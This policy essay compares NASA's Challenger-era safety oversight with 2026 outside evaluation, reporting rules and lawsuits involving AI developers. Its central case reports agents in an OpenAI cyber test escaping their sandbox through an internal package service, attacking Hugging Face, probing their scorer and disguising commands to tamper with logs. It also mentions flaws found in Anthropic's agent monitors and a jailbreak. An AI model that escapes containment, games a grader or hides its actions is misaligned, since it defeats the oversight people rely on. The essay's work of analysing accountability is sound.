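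Numbers can look more precise than they are. The mathematical model of O-ring damage assumed that erosion varied with heat raised to the power of 0.58, an exponent chosen because it gave the best fit. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The engineers had not designed the ring to burn at all, so any burning meant they did not understand the joint.

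People can weaken a numerical limit too. After engineers found cracks in turbine blades at 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, NASA made that the limit for using the blades. The last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, and later tests showed cracks at 1,150. Feynman could see that NASA had weakened the limit only because it was written down alongside the test results.

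One way to avoid false precision is to publish a range. An appendix to a 1988 report from the National Academies suggested that NASA show its estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle as a curve, which would be wider when the uncertainty was greater. For AI misuse, the curve might be very wide. If a developer multiplied four inputs and each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be 81 times too high or too low. The developer couldn't use such an estimate to show that a model met a limit of 1 in 10,000, but saying so would be more informative than calling the risk acceptable.

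Developers may also fear that a number would cause alarm, as Apollo's administrator reportedly did. A company that published a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass deaths could expect lawsuits and frightening headlines, while one that called the risk "low" would probably face neither. NASA's experience is mildly encouraging, because it resumed flights in 1988 with an official estimate of 1 in 50 and the shuttle kept flying until 2011. But the astronauts had chosen to fly. Feynman thought the most serious effect of the managers' optimism was to encourage ordinary citizens to board the shuttle as if it were as safe as an airliner. Most people whom a dangerous AI model could harm would not even have a say in its release.

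## Outside bodies with access to the records

Most people can't check a developer's estimate of risk, partly because the developer keeps much of the evidence secret. An outside body can examine that evidence for them if the developer shares enough of it and lets the body report what it finds. NASA has had outside safety advisers since the 1960s, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work in their offices.

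### NASA's safety panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule during a ground test in January 1967. The panel reviews NASA's safety studies and operating plans and publishes its advice, but it can't stop a launch. Up to four of its nine members could be NASA employees, though few were in the years before 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. The panel's support staff were generally NASA employees.

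The panel did not prevent either shuttle accident. The Presidential Commission concluded in 1986 that the panel's work had not been specific or immediate enough to prevent the loss of Challenger. In November 1996 the panel reviewed NASA's plan to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor and concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk. The panel had reached its conclusion while NASA was still putting the contract into effect, so it could judge the plan better than the results.

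In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, the panel's outgoing chairman, told Congress that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety. He was worried about postponed upgrades and ageing facilities, not foam, and he did not expect trouble on the next few flights. All the panel's members resigned in September 2003, a month after the board published its report on Columbia, amid complaints that the panel had been ineffective.

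Those complaints were partly unfair, because NASA was free to ignore good advice. But a part-time panel that reviews a whole programme is unlikely to catch a problem with one seal or one piece of foam. NASA appointed new members, and the panel later criticised the agency for not promptly declaring Starliner's thruster failures a mishap.

### The Air Force's verification letter

The Air Force gets a more direct check from the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre created in 1960. In 2003 it had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. Its engineers follow a rocket from design requirements through post-flight analysis. Before launch, they send the Air Force a formal letter stating that they have independently verified that the vehicle is ready. The corporation therefore has to take a position on each launch, which NASA's panel did not have to do.

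The Columbia board credited this work with significantly reducing engineering errors. It cited a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for the Air Force's expendable rockets, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector.

The verification probably helped, but the two rates don't show by how much. The Air Force may have paid for more testing, and commercial companies may have flown more new rockets, which fail more often. If new rockets in both sectors failed 28 per cent of the time, Benjamin and colleagues' figure for early launches, and established ones 2.9 per cent, new rockets would have had to make up almost half of commercial launches to produce a rate of 14.6 per cent. That seems too many, so new rockets probably explain only part of the gap.

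### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It had little independence in its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that these were informal pilots or research collaborations and should not be called audits. METR had to keep its findings confidential, and they were not formally expected to affect a release.

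On 15 October, Anthropic offered much better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

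METR's staff had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

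That estimate matters because one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the pace of progress to double, with automation as a plausible cause. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

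Someone who read only the public version would have learned Anthropic's conclusion but not how close a call it was. Similarly, Boeing's slides included the size of the foam that hit Columbia, but McCormack's summary did not. At Anthropic, however, an outsider had read both versions and could tell the public how they differed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

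METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

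### Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy also requires it to commission a full outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusion. Reviewers see the whole report, except anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They can publish their criticisms, including criticisms of the redactions, as long as they don't reveal confidential details.

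Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and METR's reviewers doubted the company's judgement on a closely related question. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is not highly capable, a review might not be compulsory when outsiders most need one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review, which is a useful safeguard.

The timing is less helpful, because reviewers usually receive the report after the executives have approved it. They get it within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust conduct theirs.

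Outside reviews have already found problems with Anthropic's reporting and monitoring. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

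Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy excludes its staff's relatives, partners and housemates as reviewers, but not their friends. METR has a stronger defence on money, because it relies mainly on donations and accepts none from AI companies or from employees of frontier AI companies, although the companies let it use their models for free.

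Gyges's complaint about authority is harder to answer because Anthropic could withdraw METR's access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

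Apollo Research has sent six people for four months to look for models that try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will examine training, evaluations and internal use, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has six weeks to check how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

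The terms are much more restrictive than what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilots do not meet the pledge. Six weeks is not long to learn how a company works, so a narrow scope can be suitable. But OpenAI has a say in the scope, and the most important problem may lie outside it. Apollo Research at least secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

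Apollo Research had earlier argued, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. METR investigated the attack afterwards, but an evaluator already working inside OpenAI might have been able to raise the alarm.

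### Government evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, but it can't block a release. It also helps fund METR, a private evaluator, so the public and private evaluators are not entirely separate.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also relies on developers to volunteer their models. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) considers its $15 million budget too small for systematic testing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order to set up another review, in which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency was to design it.

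De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House has decided to keep the rules for this review secret and has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Developers have no published route of appeal, and it is unclear when the 30 days begin or what happens when they run out.

The US government nevertheless issued an export-control directive on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Sexton writes that another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The shutdown lasted 19 days, and the government did not explain why it ended. Unlike METR, which has detailed evidence but no power to stop a release, these officials could stop one, though the public can't tell how much evidence they had.

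The European Commission has the clearest legal authority. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before each release.

The two tables below compare these bodies with NASA's panel and the Aerospace Corporation:

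| Body | Legal basis | What it sees | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's safety panel | Act of Congress | Safety studies and operating plans | Throughout a programme |
| Aerospace Corporation | Its role as a federally funded centre | Design, hardware, software and launch preparations | From design until after the flight |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Internal data, interviews, private Risk Report | During development and use |
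| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreements with the company | Material within an agreed scope | Varies; includes training and internal use |
| Risk Report reviewers | Anthropic's own policy | Almost the whole report | Usually after executives approve it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Models; other access varies | Often before release |
| US federal review | Executive order, but voluntary | Models; the rest is secret | Up to 30 days before release |
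| European Commission | AI Act | Documents and models it demands | Mostly after release |

| Body | Who pays | Publication and redaction | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's safety panel | NASA | Public reports | None |
| Aerospace Corporation | Government | Letter to the Air Force | Can withhold its letter; the Air Force decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Mostly donors | Publishes; Anthropic can redact | None |
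| OpenAI's four assessors | Varies; donors in METR's case | Publish; OpenAI can redact or request delays | None |
| Risk Report reviewers | Varies; no financial interest in Anthropic allowed | Publish; must protect confidential details | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Publishes some results | None |
| US federal review | Government | No duty to publish | None under the order; export controls used separately |
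| European Commission | EU | Must protect trade secrets | Can restrict or withdraw a model |

### Whether audits should be compulsory

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They want auditors to test a company's models and also to see its governance records, interview its staff and examine how it makes safety decisions. With that access, an auditor could find out whether OpenAI's chief executive followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice on Astra.

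Brundage and co-authors also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an audit. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from more demand for audits. These co-authors also know from experience what companies withhold.

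Sexton argues that audits must be compulsory because a developer can withdraw from a voluntary one. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. But the bill would not require anyone to decide before a release whether it should go ahead.

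Developers would also pay these auditors, which could tempt the auditors to be lenient. The Aerospace Corporation avoids this problem because its money comes from the government, which is the customer, rather than the rockets' manufacturers. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that governments require audits of the AI they buy.

One objection is that when an audit relies on secret evidence, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants developers to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can argue about it. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She thinks it is too early to talk of auditing because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control.

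She is probably right about the hardest questions. A company's books can be audited because accountants broadly agree on how books should be kept, and AI safety has no equivalent. But an auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who approved the release and whether anyone objected. Anthropic has committed to commission a review about once a year of whether it has followed its main procedures, though this will not show whether a model is safe.

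Another objection is that every outsider with access gives thieves one more target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses. Its precautions include codenames for unreleased models and six levels of confidentiality, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Evaluators can also reduce the risk by working on a developer's premises and equipment, but this makes them more dependent on the company.

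The shortage of auditors may be the most serious practical problem. METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff, compared with about 2,200 at the Aerospace Corporation, and developers release new models every few months. If audits became compulsory now, they would probably either delay many releases or become a formality. Brundage and colleagues would start by applying the second level of assurance to the most advanced developers, which would make better use of the few qualified auditors. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year.

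When evaluators are short of staff, it also matters what happens if a review runs out of time. De Mooy proposes letting the release go ahead unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would protect developers from endless delay and arbitrary decisions, but it would put the burden of proof on an overworked evaluator, much as Lund felt the burden was on him before Challenger's launch.

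## Reconstructing a decision afterwards

Thiokol reversed its advice on the evening before Challenger's launch, and no outside evaluator was listening. The Presidential Commission had to reconstruct that evening, and the years of decisions that led up to it, from documents and people's memories.

### How the Rogers Commission worked

President Reagan created the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident by executive order six days after the accident and gave it 120 days to report. The order, reprinted in full in the Commission's *Report to the President* (1986), required federal agencies to supply whatever information the Commission needed, as far as the law permitted, but did not mention subpoenas. The White House's backing probably made it hard for NASA to refuse requests, and Congress agreed to wait for the findings before deciding what else to do.

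The commissioners first expected to oversee an investigation run by NASA. That changed on 10 February, when they learned in a closed session that Thiokol had originally recommended against launching. After questioning the participants on 14 February, they asked NASA to keep anyone involved in the launch decision off its internal investigating teams, and began their own investigation. Their staff included four FBI agents and a metallurgist from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes.

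They relied on four main kinds of document, each with its own blind spot:

| Document | Example | What it could establish | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem report | Marshall's file on the nozzle joint | Which constraint was in force and who lifted it | Whether anyone mentioned it at a review |
| Memorandum | Boisjoly's warning of 31 July 1985 | What an engineer feared, and when | What the recipient made of it |
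| Review charts | Briefing papers for each flight | What managers had in front of them | What the presenter said aloud |
| Certificate | Kilminster's of 9 January 1986 | Who vouched for the boosters | What he knew when he signed |

Boisjoly had addressed his memo to Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering. He wrote that if a field joint failed the way the nozzle joint had on 51-B, whether it survived would be a "jump ball", and that the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Because of this memo, nobody could plausibly argue that the engineers had recognized the danger only after the accident.

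The Commission collected almost 6,300 documents, totaling more than 122,000 pages, and interviewed over 160 people. It numbered every written request it sent to NASA, and NASA kept a matching log of its replies. Justice Department specialists built one database indexing the documents and another holding the full text of the testimony. The whole collection, including the request letters, went to the National Archives, so later researchers can check what the Commission asked for as well as what it received. Vaughan used this archive when she challenged some of the Commission's conclusions.

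### Where paper and memory disagreed

The Commission had no recording of the main teleconference, but it listed 37 people it had interviewed about the call. With that many witnesses and the faxed charts, it could establish the order of events quite well.

It was harder to establish who had passed on which warning, because there was no document to show what Reinartz and Lucas said in a motel room before the main call. Reinartz testified that he told Lucas there about Thiokol's concerns. Lovingood had recommended that Lucas join the call, but Reinartz did not recall mentioning this to Lucas, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

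In other cases a document was better evidence than a witness. Mulloy claimed that the O-ring concern appeared throughout the readiness record, but Challenger's review papers showed otherwise. The shuttle's paperwork also contained many mistakes, however. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reviewed 121 sets of instructions for preparing the orbiter and found errors in 47 per cent of them. Nearly a third lacked a quality inspector's stamp. Of 479 other work documents, 29 per cent did not have the correct signatures. The Commission blamed a system so cumbersome that workers did not try very hard to use it. An investigator therefore could not tell from a missing stamp alone whether an inspection had been skipped or just not recorded.

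Documents were least useful for establishing pressure and motive. After the accident there were rumours that someone outside NASA had pushed for the launch. The main participants swore that nobody had, and the Commission believed them. The Commission was probably right, but people rarely put such pressure in writing, so the lack of a memo proved little by itself.

### Five questions about a release

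The Challenger inquiry suggests testing any launch or release decision by whether an outsider can establish what was known, what rule applied, who departed from it, who objected and who decided.

"Nobody objected" can be a satisfactory answer if there is evidence for it. How many of the questions the public can answer also depends on when someone asks. On the day Challenger launched, the public could have answered almost none of them, but by June 1986 it could answer nearly all. Passing the test doesn't show that a decision was good, since the Challenger launch passes fairly easily.

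### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, but OpenAI was testing it with some of its safeguards turned off. Because this was not a public release, the decisions to examine are the ones to run a dangerous test, let it continue and restart it.

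OpenAI disclosed a good deal about the warnings in its technical report on the incident. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could download software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. In May they began using Artifactory as a message board and found a way through it to the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and some internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI does not explain what the team did about it.

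On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

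According to OpenAI, responders identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it on 5 and 6 July.

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

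Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the attack mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report had described them as looking for solutions online. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, had already worked out the secret codes they were supposed to capture, and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one of the commands it ran. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that none of the attempts it had observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use different logs from those the investigators read, but neither report explains this.

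The inquiry had serious limits. The investigators could not question the main model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although Wijk and colleagues wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had restricted the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators gave the start of that period as 26 June, but almost every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later.

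The narrow scope matters more than the dates. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. Outsiders therefore cannot read what anyone was thinking when the tests resumed, although they can read an agent's reasoning from when it found the message board.

The test gives very different results for the two cases:

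| Question | Challenger's launch | Restart of cyber tests, 7 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What was known? | Mostly established, level by level | The security team knew of a serious breach; unclear what those who approved the restart knew |
| What rule applied? | Written rules on constraints and reporting | Not public |
| Who departed from it? | Marshall's managers, by not informing Level II | Impossible to tell without the rule |
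| Who objected? | Thiokol's engineers, by name | Not disclosed |
| Who decided? | Named officials at each level | Not disclosed |

OpenAI may have had good answers to some of these questions. It had just rebuilt the service, and its staff may have believed they had fixed the problem. But it promised afterwards to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity and approving its restoration, which suggests those rights had not been clear enough. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the repairs, but OpenAI did not say whether the group had any part in approving the original tests or the restart.

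Commenters on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised the terms, and one called for the kind of access the NTSB gets after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers. Investigators would also need to ask about the staff.

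### What developers must keep and report

Three sets of rules require large AI developers to keep or hand over some of this information. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and the Code of Practice gives its signatories a detailed way to meet them.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
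| Records to keep | Unredacted versions of published documents, for 5 years | Similar to California | Under the Code, model documentation for 10 years after release and incident records for 5 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
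| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule on records, which would have required developers to keep their full safety protocols while a model was in use and for five years afterwards. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's.

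It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents tried hard to deceive a scorer in a test designed to provoke hacking, so lawyers could argue either side. The EU's deadline for reporting cyber breaches fits the attack better, but the AI Act largely exempts research on models before they reach the market. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, the day after linking it to its agents and well within California's usual 15-day limit.

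SB 53 does require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But the public can't request these summaries or the incident reports, because the law exempts both from California's public records act. From 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual overview of the incidents.

The EU's Code comes closest to addressing the fifth question, because signatories are expected to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to publish who approved a release or whether anyone objected. A company could therefore comply fully and still leave an outsider unable to answer most of the test's questions.

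### Lawsuits and information requests

A court can make a company produce records it would never publish. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. The state bases its case on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

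Before suing OpenAI, California served it with an investigative subpoena, which the state's Attorney General announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the resulting complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap may partly reflect different definitions of an incident, which a court could examine.

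These are still one side's allegations. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

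The two sides also give different accounts of how the attack was discovered. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's report, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to the evidence, and they contacted Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, so both accounts may be partly true. Emails and alert logs could resolve the discrepancy.

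In June 2026, 42 other states subpoenaed OpenAI for records in an inquiry partly about sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued over what it called the "careless introduction" of ChatGPT. The inquiry and the lawsuit could eventually show how OpenAI approved its earlier releases, including some that the public knows about mainly through the Musk trial.

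Litigation is a poor substitute for public records. It usually starts only after harm has occurred, and lawyers look for documents that help their side. Judges often let companies keep sensitive files confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone testifies. NASA's settlement with Thiokol, for example, spared the company a formal finding of responsibility.

Anyone can request NASA's records under the Freedom of Information Act, even if they haven't been harmed and don't have a lawyer. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond. It can withhold some material, including contractors' trade secrets and frank advice given before a decision. When The New York Times requested the tape of the Challenger crew's last words, NASA released a transcript but withheld the recording to protect the families' privacy, and a court upheld the refusal in 1991.

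The Freedom of Information Act covers papers that a federal agency holds, not everything in a contractor's files. Boisjoly's memo was marked "company private", and a reporter who had asked NASA for it in 1985 would probably have got nothing. A reporter today would have roughly the same difficulty getting an AI developer's internal papers.

### Whether records discourage candour

The main objection to keeping such records is that people write less honestly when they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read them. An engineer who would have written "I think this could kill someone" in an email may say it in person instead, and a manager can more easily forget a spoken warning.

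The Hugging Face case offers some support for this worry. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that while writing their report they were aware that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI describes its outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, as "retained to assist counsel", an arrangement that can help a company keep their work confidential in court. But in 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the bank had hired the consultant through its lawyers.

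The Challenger files suggest the opposite. Boisjoly wrote bluntly, and in October 1985 Ebeling opened a memo about delays to the seal task force with the word "HELP!" But both men were writing to colleagues, perhaps without imagining that a presidential commission would read their memos, and nobody can know how many memos other engineers decided not to write.

Aviation has ways to protect frank accounts while still keeping records. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers. It removes their names, and regulators usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation that someone reports within ten days. The NTSB publishes its conclusions about a crash, but the law bars their use as evidence in a suit for damages. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board promised many witnesses confidentiality. This may have made them more open, but it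 left outsiders less able to check the board's findings than those of the Rogers Commission.

AI regulators could borrow from these arrangements by protecting an engineer's speculation about what went wrong while requiring the company to keep a record of the basic facts, for which candour matters much less. Recording who approved the restart of OpenAI's cyber tests on 7 July, at what time, and what problems they had been told about would not have required anyone to be especially frank.
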